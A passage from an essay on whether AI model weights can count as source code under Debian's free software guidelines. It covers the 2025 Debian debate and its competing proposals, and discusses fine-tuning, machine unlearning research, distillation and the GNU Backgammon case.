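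Switching base models is weaker evidence than fine-tuning them, because it replaces the model instead of changing it. Hartman raises this difficulty himself, noting that Debian's packagers mostly update minified JavaScript by replacing it with a new version. The project has still decided that this is not enough, because it wants individuals to be able to make arbitrary changes to the code. He thinks models are different because their training data is so unmanageable. His example is DeepSeek's mathematics model, which the company built on its earlier code model. Working from the original data, he says, would require a large part of the Common Crawl archive, the scripts and random seeds that selected the mathematical pages, the training data of any language model that helped with the selection, and all the same things for the code model.

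Hartman is probably right that only well-funded organisations could do this. That explains why people don't change the data, but it doesn't make swapping one base model for another a modification, so his argument has to depend on fine-tuning.

### Patches, saved worlds and libraries

Russ Allbery doubted that even fine-tuning is a modification in the relevant sense. In April 2025 Allbery compared it to using a library, which is ready-made code that other programs call. Nearly everyone who uses libc, the basic library on a Debian system, builds on it without changing it. Debian still requires libc's source code because people occasionally need to change the library itself.

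Hartman disagreed in *Proposal Alternative*. Full fine-tuning reminded him of working in Smalltalk, a programming system that keeps all its programs and data together in one running "world". A Smalltalk programmer changes the world from inside while it runs, then saves all of it to disk as an image. The next programmer starts from that image instead of rebuilding it from scratch. Hartman compared LoRA to a patch file, a short list of changes that users apply to somebody else's program. Section 4 of Debian's guidelines accepts software whose authors forbid modified copies of the source, as long as they let others distribute patches alongside it.

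Hartman has the stronger argument on the main point. A program that calls libc leaves libc unchanged, while full fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, and the model then behaves differently even on questions outside the new examples. LoRA is closer to Allbery's library because the original file can stay intact, but merging the adapter into the weights changes them too.

The analogies work less well as an argument that weights are source. Smalltalk programmers can read the code for any part of their system, and a patch under section 4 applies to source code that people can read, but an adapter is a file of numbers that changes another file of numbers. A text opposing models without data, which Debian published for the same debate, raises this objection. It says that if the developer of such a model fixes a security problem, users receive either a new model or a list of changed numbers,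 and only the developer can understand what the fix does.

People can also patch compiled programs without using the source code. Another participant in the Debian discussion does this to libc, changing the directory where it looks for other libraries. He thought that "*some* modifications" of a model without its data were no more impressive than that. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes a project that comes close to doing the same with a model. Its developers fine-tuned a Nemotron model by training through the compressed weights that the vendor had released for everyday use. Their file matches the vendor's bit for bit, except for the weights in the parts they adapted.

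People can change much more by fine-tuning a model's weights than by editing a compiled binary. Replacing a path in the libc binary with another of the same length is easy, but adding a substantial new function by editing the machine code would be very laborious. With a few thousand examples and ordinary training software, people can teach a model a new style, task or specialist vocabulary, or train away its refusals. A reader commenting on LWN's *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025) went further and called the weights a suitable stand-in for the original data. That is too strong, since nobody can recover the full training text from the weights, but it is about right for what most people need.

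### Training and compiling

Opponents often say that training is a kind of compiling. The Debian text illustrates this argument with Emacs, a text editor. A compiler turns the source file emacs.c into the Emacs program, and training software likewise turns data into a model, so the data is the model's source.

Some defenders of open-weight models reply that this comparison is circular. In their view, the weights and inference code are the program, and the data, fine-tuning and preference training are tools the developer used to write it. If someone asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write an app and publishes the code, they argue, hardly anyone would say that Anthropic must also release Claude's weights and training data for the app to be open source.

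The app's code is the output of an automatic process, like a compiled program, yet people treat it as source because they can read and edit it. So being an output doesn't disqualify weights as source. The example also raises a problem for a distinction that Allbery relied on. Mahinovs had imagined a programming tool whose settings an experienced user carefully arranges through the menus, and which saves them only as a dump of its memory. Allbery agreed that this file would be its own source, but only because a person had made it directly, whereas an automated process makes a model. If that were the rule, code written by a chatbot would have no source either.

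But weights are not readable like the app's code, so their defenders have to rely on fine-tuning alone and accept a kind of source that people can change but not read. Hartman accepts this. He thinks models are hard to understand even with the training data, and that someone could hide a bias in a large dataset where others would struggle to find it. He also thinks Debian has always cared more about whether people can modify software than about whether they can see how it works.

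Opponents also raise a good objection about cost. If a programmer spends $100,000 on computing to compile a program, the compiled file clearly doesn't become source. People might patch it because recompiling was expensive, but they would still want the source text. Defenders of weights can't answer this by saying only that retraining costs too much. A better answer is that fine-tuning would often be the sensible method even if retraining were cheap. The firm with 5,000 help-desk answers has no reason to edit the web pages in SmolLM2's training data. It wants to add something, and the weights are a good place to do that. For changes that would be easier to make in the data, such as removing every trace of one data source, the comparison with an expensive compiler is fair.

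### What people can change without the original data

The Debian text says the weights are not enough for several changes: a new tokeniser (to support another language, for instance), a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), a different way of encoding the position of each word, and a better network design. It says those who treat fine-tuning as the only kind of modification ignore the minority who understand models well enough to make deeper changes.

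Some of these changes are more feasible than the Debian text implies. Each entry in a model's vocabulary has its own row of weights, so a developer who wants better support for Nepali can add rows for common Nepali word pieces and continue training on Nepali text, which need not come from the original data. An outsider could also try to lengthen the context window much as SmolLM2's team did, but starting from the final weights and using other long documents. Both changes require training code and a lot of text, so Debian is right that the weights alone are not enough, but the code and text need not be the ones used to train the original model.

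Changing a network's design is harder, because weights trained for one arrangement of calculations may have no obvious place in another. A developer can train a new network to imitate the old model's answers, but this produces a second model and is closer to rebuilding the old one than to modifying it.

Removing something a model has learned is also difficult because fine-tuning may only suppress it. Suppose a company wants a chatbot with no knowledge of its competitors. It could delete every mention of them from the training data and retrain, which would be reliable but very expensive, or it could fine-tune the chatbot not to discuss them. Mahinovs counts this kind of fine-tuning among the freedoms that weights provide. He compares a model to map data, which people can correct or cut down without repeating the original surveys, and says that users can add knowledge about their own island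 to a model or limit what it says. But deleting a country from a map file removes it, whereas a fine-tuned chatbot may still have the information in its weights, and a user may find a way to get it out.

Hartman is more optimistic about bias. He favours newer methods such as ORPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. His own experiments suggested to him that the results for smaller models might already be good enough for free software, but he gives no measurements. His claim is also about how the model behaves, so it would more easily satisfy someone who wants fairer answers than someone who has to show that a particular document no longer influences the model.

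Finally, Mahinovs argued that a developer stranded on a desert island would be better off with a model's weights than without them. Allbery answered that the same is true of all proprietary software, and that Debian has never accepted a program merely because having it is better than having nothing. He was also wary of the case for weights because it was so convenient for everyone. Treating training data as source code is so impractical that he felt tempted to find a reason why it isn't source. He would rather have Debian say openly that it probably can't treat training data as source in general, and then decide what to do.

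## The case for training data, training code or a description of the data

People who reject weights as source usually start from how the weights are produced. Mo Zhou compares producing them to compiling Emacs, in an appendix to a proposal that Debian published. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) names Zhou as the proposer of the rule, which opposes models without their data.

| | Input | Tool | Output |
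|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling Emacs | emacs.c | gcc, a compiler | the Emacs program |
| Training a model | training data | training software | weights |

Zhou argued that if emacs.c is source code, then so is the training data. Stoutner (2025) described the weights as "compiled training data" in the mailing-list thread *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*.

The comparison fits in several ways. Nobody writes weights by hand, just as nobody writes the Emacs program file by hand. To make the model better at mathematics, SmolLM2's developers looked for better pages about mathematics. Verhelst (2025) pointed out in the same thread that Debian already counts files that aren't program text as source code, including SVG drawings, LibreOffice documents and the layered image files of GIMP.

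The middle column fits less well. Zhou puts the training software in gcc's place but then counts it as part of the preferred form, although nobody calls gcc part of the source of Emacs. Some training software, such as the general libraries that calculate gradients, is like a compiler. But the network's design, the learning rates and the data mixture are specific to one model, so they are more like build scripts, which the GPL requires distributors to supply.

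A post in *Training data access*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, objects that training data is separate from the model, whereas source code is a form of the program and describes it in full detail. The weights and inference code already define every operation the model will carry out, whether or not anyone knows the data, and the data does little to explain the model's decisions. The data can also be a poor guide to what the model can do. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scraps of French inside English documents.

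This objection is a problem for anyone who expects to learn how a model behaves by reading its data. It matters less for the preferred-form test, which depends only on what people would work from to change the model.

### A chatbot that knows nothing about a competitor

Suppose the company that wants a chatbot with no knowledge of its competitors is a printer maker whose only rival is Acme, and that it has all of SmolLM2's data and training code.

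It first has to find the passages about Acme. A search for the name misses pages that mention only "the Ohio printer maker" or "the company", and it returns pages about other Acmes. *LMEnt* (2025) describes an index of English Wikipedia that handles such cases by combining hyperlinks, software that matches names to entries in a database, and software that works out what words like "it" refer to. The index finds passages about a given subject better than a text search does. But it needed 7.3 million annotations for Wikipedia alone, and Wikipedia is much smaller than SmolLM2's training data.

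The company must also decide how much text to cut. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) further trained a small English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, after removing 500 facts from the Persian text. In one version they deleted only the sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as "Einstein" and "physics", and the model could still pick up some of the facts from what remained. Deleting every sentence that mentioned the subject left far less to learn from. So the company should remove everything about Acme, including sentences that don't mention printers. It could instead keep the sentences and hide the name. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events, so that the models cannot attach facts to those names.

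A company that has the training data can remove an unwanted subject and retrain the model. Rathi and Radford did this with medicine. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights on FineWeb-Edu, one of the main collections used to train SmolLM2, after removing either whole medical documents or only the medical words and phrases. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that bone cysts were a type of bacteria. Removing only the medical words made the models slightly worse at biology, but not at other subjects. Removing words worked much better than removing documents. The largest model trained without the medical words predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about a thirtieth when whole documents were removed.

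*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that even retraining a model without particular examples removes only their influence, not what the model can work out from the rest of the data. A model that has never seen a copyrighted picture of Spider-Man may still draw something that resembles him. Similarly, a chatbot that has read a lot about printers could guess fairly well what Acme sells, and it could use whatever a customer tells it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights without text on certain dangerous areas of biology. The models lacked the knowledge, but they answered questions well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

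SmolLM2's main training run cost about $250,000, and the company would have to pay for another whenever a new competitor appeared. Fine-tuning the chatbot to change the subject when a customer mentions Acme might cost a few hundred dollars. But O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds only a thin "wrapper".

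### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the result of retraining without paying for it. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the company would run the training rule backwards on text about Acme:

new *w* = *w* + *η* × *g*

Ordinary training has a minus sign here. With a plus sign, each step makes the model worse at predicting the text. *FAME* (2025) cites an estimate that unlearning can be more than 100,000 times cheaper than retraining, which for SmolLM2 would mean about $2.50. The company also needs examples of what the model should forget, which *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) calls a fundamental requirement of all these methods. It could probably collect new examples for a subject like Acme, but to remove the influence of one particular document, it would need that document.

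Recent evidence suggests that much of the knowledge stays in the weights. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared unlearned models with models retrained without the data. The unlearned models' outputs often showed no sign of the data, but in many cases their internal representations differed from the retrained models' by more than the retrained models differed from one another. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) found that a simple linear calculation on a model's internal representations could recover information about the supposedly forgotten data. The knowledge can also come back by accident. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless text tended to restore what a model had unlearned, which ideally would not happen with a retrained model. So if the printer company made its chatbot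 unlearn Acme and then fine-tuned it on the company's own help-desk answers, some of the knowledge of Acme might return.

Ordinary tests can miss this. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that a model may seem to have forgotten something in one language and still reveal it in another. Many tests also use invented people, whose details researchers fine-tune into a model and then try to remove. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), two models that handle images and text lost such details much faster than they lost knowledge from their original training. Acme is the harder kind of target because SmolLM2 would have learned about it in its original training.

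Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, proved a limit on methods that, like gradient ascent, use only the examples the model should forget. They considered two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and applied the same unlearning steps to both. After enough steps *t*, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least

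*C* × (1 + *ρ*)^(2*t*)

where *C* and *ρ* are positive numbers that depend on the data, the earlier training and the step size. If *ρ* is 0.1, every 50 further steps multiply this lower bound by nearly 14,000. The two models therefore cannot both end up close to the one model that retraining would produce. The proof covers only linear models, but Yu and colleagues saw a similar divergence in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion weights. When they varied the order of the fine-tuning stages and then applied identical unlearning, the damage to scores on a school mathematics test varied by over 20 per cent.

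The proof does not apply to methods that also use the data the model should keep. So even people who cannot afford to retrain have a reason to want the original data, or at least something like it.

Filtering lasts longer than unlearning, by a margin that depends on the filter. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical articles until the models predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The unlearned model needed only a thirteenth as much text as the one trained without medical words, but two-thirds as much as the one trained without medical documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a training collection. Their model of about a billion weights then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, to catch up, though it may have learned the articles' style sooner than the facts. They note that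 any rule for selecting data only estimates what will teach a model about a subject. Adding unlearning steps throughout training raised the amount of text needed to 2.1 million tokens, but only someone with the data and the training code can do that.

The company can stop its chatbot from talking about Acme by modifying the weights. But if it has to show that Acme's documents had no influence on the model, it needs to retrain without them, and for that purpose the comparison with emacs.c is a good one.

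### Keeping and publishing the data

In April 2025 Allbery gave practical reasons for doubting that Debian could treat training data as source. The data is often huge, and he thought few people would want it except to check that the model was free software. Common Crawl's April 2025 crawl takes up about 109 terabytes compressed, some 30,000 times as much as SmolLM2's weights. Filtered text is much smaller, but SmolLM2's two web collections would still take up around 20 terabytes at four bytes per token. According to the forum post against the compiler analogy, everyone who passed on the model would also have to make sure the data stayed available, and datasets can disappear from the web.

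Allbery also worried about the cost of checking. Debian can compile a program to check that it has the right source. With a model, it would have to repeat the training to know whether it had been given the real data, possibly at more expense than it could justify. Even then it might not be sure, because training usually involves some randomness and the new weights may not match the old ones.

Some developers have lost their training data or never thought to organise it. Zacchiroli had looked for the training materials for gnubg, a backgammon program. The training program was apparently available under the GPL, and the data was apparently available without a licence. He and Allbery thought that copyright probably didn't cover the data, but Zacchiroli still could not see how Debian would accept these unlicensed files while refusing others.

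People who do get the data may find it hard to use for small changes. If the billing program charges the wrong tax, a programmer can trace the mistake to one line and fix it, but people can rarely trace the effect of a single document in the training data. A page of 1,000 tokens that SmolLM2 read twice made up about one part in 5.5 billion of its training, and Bogen and colleagues say there is no clean way to locate one training example in the weights. Passages that a model has memorised almost word for word are among the exceptions. Somebody who corrects a date on one page and retrains may see no difference, so useful changes to the data tend to involve whole subjects or sources.

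Many developers could not legally publish their training data even if they had kept it all. Most web pages are copyrighted, and even if courts allow developers to copy them for training, that may not permit anyone to distribute the copies under a free licence. With billions of pages, developers cannot ask every copyright holder for permission, and some would have good reason to refuse. Hartman observed that the people who hold the copyright in spam or viruses do not share the interests of those who train filters against them. The copyright status of chess games can also be unclear. Allbery considered the moves to be facts that anyone may copy, but he did not know whether adding marks such as "!" and "??" for good and bad moves would create something copyrightable.

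Private data would be a problem even without copyright. A hospital might lawfully train a model on patients' records under strict conditions, but it could hardly publish those records. European law also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have organisations delete their personal data. That right would be hard to honour once Debian had copied a dataset to its mirrors around the world, where Mahinovs thinks it might have to stay for decades.

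In another appendix to the proposal, also on Debian's website, Zhou accepted that almost no useful model would qualify for the main archive as a result. Zhou contrasted this with the early days of free software, when one person could write a program like Emacs.

### Training code on its own

Training code avoids most of these difficulties. It is small, people can read it, and its developers usually have the right to publish it. Even without the data, readers can learn how the network is laid out and how the developers scored and filtered their pages, and may spot mistakes in either. They can also train a model with the code on their own text.

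Hardly anyone thinks the training code alone is enough to count as source. The same code produces a different model when it is run on different text, so someone who has only the code has nothing to start from if they want to change a released model. The data isn't enough without the code either. Yu and colleagues trained models on the same datasets in different orders and found that the models behaved differently, and the training order is part of the code and its settings.

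That may be why people argue so little about training code. Mahinovs (2025), in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, opposed requiring the data itself, but said that all the software needed to create and transform the data, train the model and use it must be free software in Debian's main archive. As far as he knew, he said, nobody had proposed otherwise. Hartman's *Proposal Alternative* was a little more lenient and would in some cases accept a model with only the tools for further fine-tuning, if its developers worked that way themselves.

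For some models, the training code might be the whole source. A program can learn backgammon by playing against itself, so that the code and the rules of the game generate all the data. A reader commenting on LWN's *Distributions quote of the week* (2025), which reprinted part of Allbery's message, asked what should happen if the training data never left the computer's memory. This is not much of a problem for the backgammon program, because anyone can run the code to produce more games and nobody is likely to want to edit the old ones.

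### The description as source

Most language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, which their training code cannot generate. In *Draft* (May 2025), Aigars Mahinovs proposed that the "real source code" for these models is the training data information, a description of what the data is and how the developers obtained and processed it. He took the term from the Open Source Initiative. The data itself would count as an intermediate product. If retraining is too expensive to be practical, developers would also have to provide a way to modify the model directly.

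Mahinovs explained the idea with Bison, a tool that generates C code from a short grammar file. A compiler then turns that code into part of a program. To change the program, programmers edit the grammar file and run Bison again, even though the C code looks like source. Mahinovs compared the scripts that gather and filter training data to the grammar file, and changing the gathered text by hand to editing Bison's output.

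This is a convincing account of how people work. Rathi and Radford removed medical content by training a classifier and setting a threshold, and the printer company would add Acme to a filter rather than read trillions of tokens. But when Mahinovs asked Stoutner which form would be preferable to modify, Stoutner still chose the raw data.

Mahinovs did not always ask for the same thing. On 7 May he wanted a section of documentation that explained how to gather and process the data, but about a week later he was talking about a pipeline that others could run again. People can edit and rerun a pipeline, but with only documentation they must first write the software it describes.

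The comparison with Bison also has a serious weakness. A given version of Bison always produces the same C code from the same grammar file, but a script that collects web pages gets different results each time because sites change or disappear. Someone who follows a written description will also make many small choices differently and end up with a similar dataset but a different model, which Zhou called "a mimic of the original work". The printer company might not mind, since it wants a new model. But a writer who suspects that the released model was trained on her book cannot confirm it by looking at a dataset that someone else collected later.

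Mahinovs answered that a substantially equivalent model is good enough. Debian's guidelines don't require that anyone be able to rebuild a program bit for bit, and old software often needs skilled work before it will compile again. He also suggested that a package could link to a frozen copy of the data, held by an organisation such as Common Crawl, and that Debian could check automatically that the file was still there and had not changed size. His draft mentions hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, which would be a better check because somebody could alter a file without changing its size.

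A frozen public copy of the data removes most of the objection, but it also removes most of the disagreement between Mahinovs and those who want the data, since everyone can then download it. They would mainly be arguing about who should host it and under what licence. The private email used to train a spam filter can't be made public, so outsiders have only the description and can't tell how well it matches the data the filter learned from.

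### When another model supplies the data

All these proposals are harder to apply when the data comes from another model. Llama models generated a million conversations for SmolLM2. Models also help select training data for other models. Rathi and Radford used Claude to label examples for their medical filters, and O'Brien and colleagues used a Llama model to compile the list of suspect words for their own filters.

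Someone who treats data as source can treat the generated conversations as source too. People can read and edit them, much as they can edit code that a chatbot wrote. But if SmolLM2's developers wanted a different tone, they would probably change the prompts and have Llama write new conversations. By Mahinovs's reasoning about Bison, the prompts would then be the source, the conversations would be an intermediate product and Llama would be the tool. He also requires all software used to create the data to be free. If models count as software, as Allbery thinks they do, Llama would have to be free, and a closed model such as Claude would not meet the requirement.

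Simon Josefsson jokingly raised a similar problem with Mahinovs, asking whether Debian could replace the source code of sudo, a program that lets users run commands as an administrator, with a prompt telling a language model to write a secure substitute. Mahinovs called that silly, but he saw nothing wrong with developers using a model to write code that they then review. A million conversations are much harder to review, and Hugging Face relied on smaller Llama models to screen them.

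Distillation ties a model, called the student, more closely to the teacher model it learns from. In ordinary training, the program compares the student's prediction with the one token that really came next. In a common form of distillation, it compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's for every token in the vocabulary:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for the token) × log(student's probability for the token)

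If the teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.7 and "rug" 0.2, the student learns that "rug" was also a reasonable choice. A text that contains only "mat" does not show this. Developers could publish the teacher's probabilities as data, but with SmolLM2's vocabulary and two bytes per probability, they would take up about 98 kilobytes for each token of text, or roughly a million terabytes for 11 trillion tokens. Developers can instead save only the highest few probabilities for each token, or run the teacher during training and save none. If they save none, nobody can train the same student from the text alone.

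Developers sometimes change a student model by changing its teacher. Rathi and Radford describe work by Lee and colleagues, who took a model that had unlearned something and distilled it into a new model trained from scratch. The new model could match one trained only on harmless data. The printer company could try this with Acme. It would then be changing the student by editing the teacher's weights, so under the preferred-form test the teacher would seem to be part of the student's source.

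In reinforcement learning, much of the training text does not exist before training starts. Developers give the model tasks, such as programming exercises, in an environment where it can write and run code. A grader scores each attempt, for instance by running tests on the code, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model therefore learns from its own attempts, which change as its weights change. Publishing these attempts would help people study the training, but not repeat it with a stricter grader, because that would lead to different attempts. Developers who want a different result edit the tasks, the environment or the grader. These are largely ordinary code, so they are easy to call source. But the grader may itself be a model trained on people's ratings, in which case someone also has to decide what counts as the grader's source.

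Under Hartman's parity condition, whether a teacher model is part of the source depends, oddly, on whether the developer has its weights. A company that distils a small model from a large private one, and would go back to the large one to make changes, fails the condition because it is holding back a more preferred form. A team that paid to use a commercial chatbot to write its training conversations could pass, because it has no chatbot weights to hold back.

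A student can pick up its teacher's mistakes and opinions, while gcc has little influence on what Emacs does, which is a reason not to treat every teacher as a general-purpose tool like gcc. If the teacher counts as source, its own training data seems to count too. By that standard, even SmolLM2 lacks part of its source. Hugging Face published its weights, data and training code, but Meta has not published the training data of the Llama models that wrote the conversations.

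## How Debian tried to apply its rules to models

Debian can't leave such questions open indefinitely, because its volunteers have to accept or reject the files that people upload. Debian's *The DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team* describes the team that reviews each new package. Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue* requires the team to name the guideline, licence conflict or policy rule behind every rejection. Packages that satisfy the DFSG can go into main, the section of the archive that makes up Debian proper. Contrib holds free software that needs something from outside main, and non-free holds software that Debian may legally distribute but that doesn't satisfy the guidelines. When developers disagree about what a guideline means, they can hold a general resolution, a vote open to all of them.

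### Free models and toxic candy

Mo Zhou first raised the problem of neural networks in 2018, but the discussion ended without a conclusion. A year later, while looking at a package of datasets and trained models for two language-processing toolkits, he decided to write some rules. In *Bits from /me*, Zhou (2019) announced a draft policy that classed models as free, "ToxicCandy" or non-free.

A later version of the draft, quoted in *Clarification regarding "complete training program" in ML policy draft* (Gard, 2021), required a free model to have a free licence, free training data (or a free simulator) that anyone could obtain anonymously, and a training program that was "present and complete". A ToxicCandy model also had a free licence, but its training data was unknown or non-free.

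The draft also listed unknown or non-free data among the things that made a model non-free, so Hutchings (2019), replying to *Bits from /me*, asked whether ToxicCandy was meant to be a subset of non-free. If so, the name was only a warning; otherwise, the draft still had to explain where in the archive these models belonged. Another developer worried that such a loaded name would stop people thinking rationally about the models, and Zhou offered "SemiFree" instead. Hartman, who six years later argued for accepting many of these models, liked "toxic candy" because it conveyed in two words that they were appealing and problematic. He added that Debian could narrow the class if it later decided that some of them were free.

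In July 2019 Zhou published a revision, *Preparing* (2019), which moved some ToxicCandy models into a new class, "sourceless", for models that would cause no serious problem even if they misbehaved. The preferred-form test does not depend on how much harm a program could do. But Zhou had been thinking about harm since his first announcement, in which he asked developers to discuss any package that used a neural network for a critical task, such as face login, running spoken commands or driving a car, because an attacker can control a network's response by making small changes to its input.

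Zhou wanted to merge the draft into Debian's official policy manual. It remained unofficial, but developers still consulted it. In *ML-policy in action?* (2024), the maintainer of opus, a widely used audio format, asked what to do about a new version that included a model. The training code was public and all the listed datasets had free licences, but the data came to about 80 gigabytes compressed. RNNoise, another audio model, also had free code and data, according to *Debian & libre machine learning models?* (2024). So some useful models met Zhou's strictest conditions or came close, though they were much smaller than a modern chatbot.

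Keeping the training program "present and complete" can also be difficult. Gard had used a model with a free licence and free data. Its authors had published their full training program more than five years earlier, but the program depended on software that was by then only partly available. He got it working again, but asked what Debian should do when nobody could, and whether running the program inside a simulated five-year-old computer would count.

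### What Zacchiroli found out about GNU Backgammon

Debian has included GNU Backgammon since 2001, as Pappacoda (2025) recalled in the conference talk *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)*. The package, gnubg, includes the weights of its neural network, but for more than 20 years hardly anyone asked where the source for those weights was.

In 2018 Allbery, then the package's maintainer, considered the weights the preferred form. As far as he knew, the program's developers had no data or other resources beyond what was in the package, and would make changes as any user would, by training the network further or starting again with a new one. By April 2025 he was much less sure. He wrote that he had treated the weights as source by default, without really thinking about it, and no longer knew whether he could defend that.

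Zacchiroli had to ask on gnubg's mailing list where to find the training program and the unlicensed data, and he received some of the links only in private email. He downloaded both but could not repeat the training. The first obstacle was that the training program used Python 2, an old version of the language that current Debian releases no longer include.

So more material existed than Allbery thought in 2018. His conclusion might still be right, because the developers may not want to return to the old data. But applying the parity rule requires knowing what developers have and what they would use, and the package's maintainer didn't know.

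The data would cause Debian fewer problems than web text would. The weights take up less than a megabyte and the data around 80 megabytes, so both would be easy to store. The records are mostly of games against other programs, and copyright is less of an obstacle. A working training program could also generate new game records if these were lost, which isn't possible with a collection of web pages.

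### The four proposals of 2025

In April 2025 Zhou proposed a general resolution, and three other developers drafted alternatives.

| Proposal | What a model would need to enter main | What happens to other models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou | The original training data and training program | The text leaves open whether non-free may hold them |
| Hartman | A practical way to modify it, with no better form held back by its developers | No rule |
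| Mahinovs | Complete training data information, and a way to modify the model directly if retraining is impractical | No rule |
| Glaser | Free, available data, training software in main, and an effectively identical rebuild | Non-free if the training was lawful and honoured every licence, otherwise nowhere in Debian |

The version of Zhou's text on Debian's official page excludes from main any model released "without original training data or program". Ian Jackson, who supported the proposal, noticed that this was ambiguous. He took it to mean that a free model needs both the data and the program, and that both must be in main, but someone else could read it as requiring only that they be available somewhere.

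Hartman's *Proposal Alternative* covers software that incorporates a model, not models alone. Under it, Debian could accept as source the original data, a base model with the data for any fine-tuning, or, in some cases, a model with tools for further training. In *Draft*, Mahinovs asks for a description of the data instead.

Thorsten Glaser's rule is the strictest. The last version, his *Counter-Proposal* (2025), allows two ways to show that the data produces the model. Debian can train the model while building the package, or someone can train it separately and get the same result. The two sets of weights need not match bit for bit, but experts must find no functional difference between them. The package's copyright file would also have to include the notices from all the training material, except what Debian already packages separately. Glaser compares a generative model to lossy compression,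 so he treats these notices like those for any other files compiled into a program.

### Three models under four rules

Debian never had to apply any of these texts, but their wording gives fairly clear results for most models. The table shows whether each of three models could enter main.

| Proposal | GNU Backgammon | Open-weight language model under a permissive licence | Fully open language model trained partly on data nobody can relicense |
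|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Only after more work | No | No on Jackson's reading |
| Hartman | Probably | Only inside some packages | Probably |
| Mahinovs | Yes, if somebody documents the data | Usually no | Yes |
| Glaser | Only after a successful rebuild | No, and probably not non-free either | No |

Zacchiroli's "gut feeling" was that GNU Backgammon could stay in main under Zhou's rule if people put significant work into it and repeated the training at least once. They would have to update the training program and persuade Debian to accept the unlicensed data. Hartman suspected that further training would work for this program, and in 2018 Allbery had expected its developers to change it that way. Hartman's rule would therefore probably allow the weights if the package came with working training tools. Mahinovs would require a proper account of how the developers made and used the game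 records. That information is now scattered among poorly documented links.

Glaser's requirement for an effectively identical rebuild is harder to meet. If nobody recorded the random numbers used in the original training, a new network might play just as well but choose different moves in close positions. The practical solution would be to train a replacement, record everything, and ship the new weights instead of the old ones. Glaser's text allows time for this by giving models already in the first release of Debian 12, in 2023, an extra four years before the problem could keep them out of a new release.

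An open-weight language model without its training data clearly fails Zhou's test. Whether it passes Hartman's depends on who distributes it. If the company that trained the model offers it as a standalone package, and would use its private data to improve it, the company is withholding a more preferred form. But if a word processor includes the same model, and the word processor's developers only fine-tune it and sometimes replace it with another, those developers are the upstream under Hartman's rule. They withhold nothing if they publish their fine-tuning data. The same file could then be acceptable inside the word processor but not by itself.

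Under Mahinovs's rule, Debian would reject most open-weight models because their developers don't fully describe the training data. A developer who did describe it fully could get a model into main without publishing any of the data. Under Glaser's rule, a model with secret training data would probably not qualify even for non-free, because Debian could neither check that the training honoured every licence nor list the copyright notices.

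The proposals disagree most about fully open models such as SmolLM2 and Olmo 3. Anyone can download their training data, so on a literal reading of Zhou's text they aren't released "without" it. The models fail on Jackson's reading because Debian can't put web pages in main without their authors' permission. The datasets would also be too big. Zacchiroli thought Debian could not practically distribute the dataset of a high-quality language model even if all of it were free.

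Hartman's rule would probably admit these models, because users can modify the weights and nobody is hiding the data. But if the fine-tuning set includes the data that can't be relicensed, Debian might not be able to supply everything his rule requires. Mahinovs's rule suits them best, since they come with detailed descriptions and can be fine-tuned directly, and under it the licence of an intermediate product doesn't matter, though his draft allows for changes if courts later decide that it should. Glaser wrote in an LWN comment that under his rule a model trained on non-free data could go only into non-free, not contrib. Even that would require the developers to have respected the licence of every page they used.

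### What strict rules would do in practice

Zhou had accepted that his rule would keep almost every useful model out of main. In the same appendix on Debian's website, he wrote that most AI software in Debian would therefore have to download its models from the internet. He thought this would not trouble users, who mostly download models already. He expected people to criticise Debian for being too conservative, but Debian would avoid handling packages of more than ten gigabytes and overloading the thousands of servers that copy its archive.

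Zacchiroli was more concerned about the downloads. He predicted that maintainers would have to patch many programs to fetch a model on first use, or drop the packages. Users would get the same models, but without the security and the network of mirrors that Debian provides for its own files. People who only wanted to fine-tune a model would no longer find what they needed in the archive. He could not see how this helped deliver software freedom.

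I think he is right about large language models, where a strict rule mostly changes where users get the file. A strict rule could achieve more for small models.

 A maintainer who has to look for the data behind a program like GNU Backgammon may well find it, as Zacchiroli did.

### The withdrawal

Nobody knew how many packages the rule would affect. In April, Simon McVittie had asked for an estimate, which Debian normally expects before a policy change. Allbery could name only gnubg with confidence. Hartman wrote in his proposal that he would be delighted if Debian did not vote yet.

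Zhou withdrew the resolution in May 2025. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he explained that the community was not ready and that people with other views had had too little time to prepare their options. His proposal, which had eight supporters, was the only one on the official page, and he thought a vote without real alternatives would be less convincing. He still wanted it on the ballot if another proposal gained enough supporters.

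He also planned to search the whole archive for models. He sketched a program that would flag data files with more than 1,000 numbers, files in common formats for storing weights, and binary files it could not identify. People would then check the flagged files by hand.

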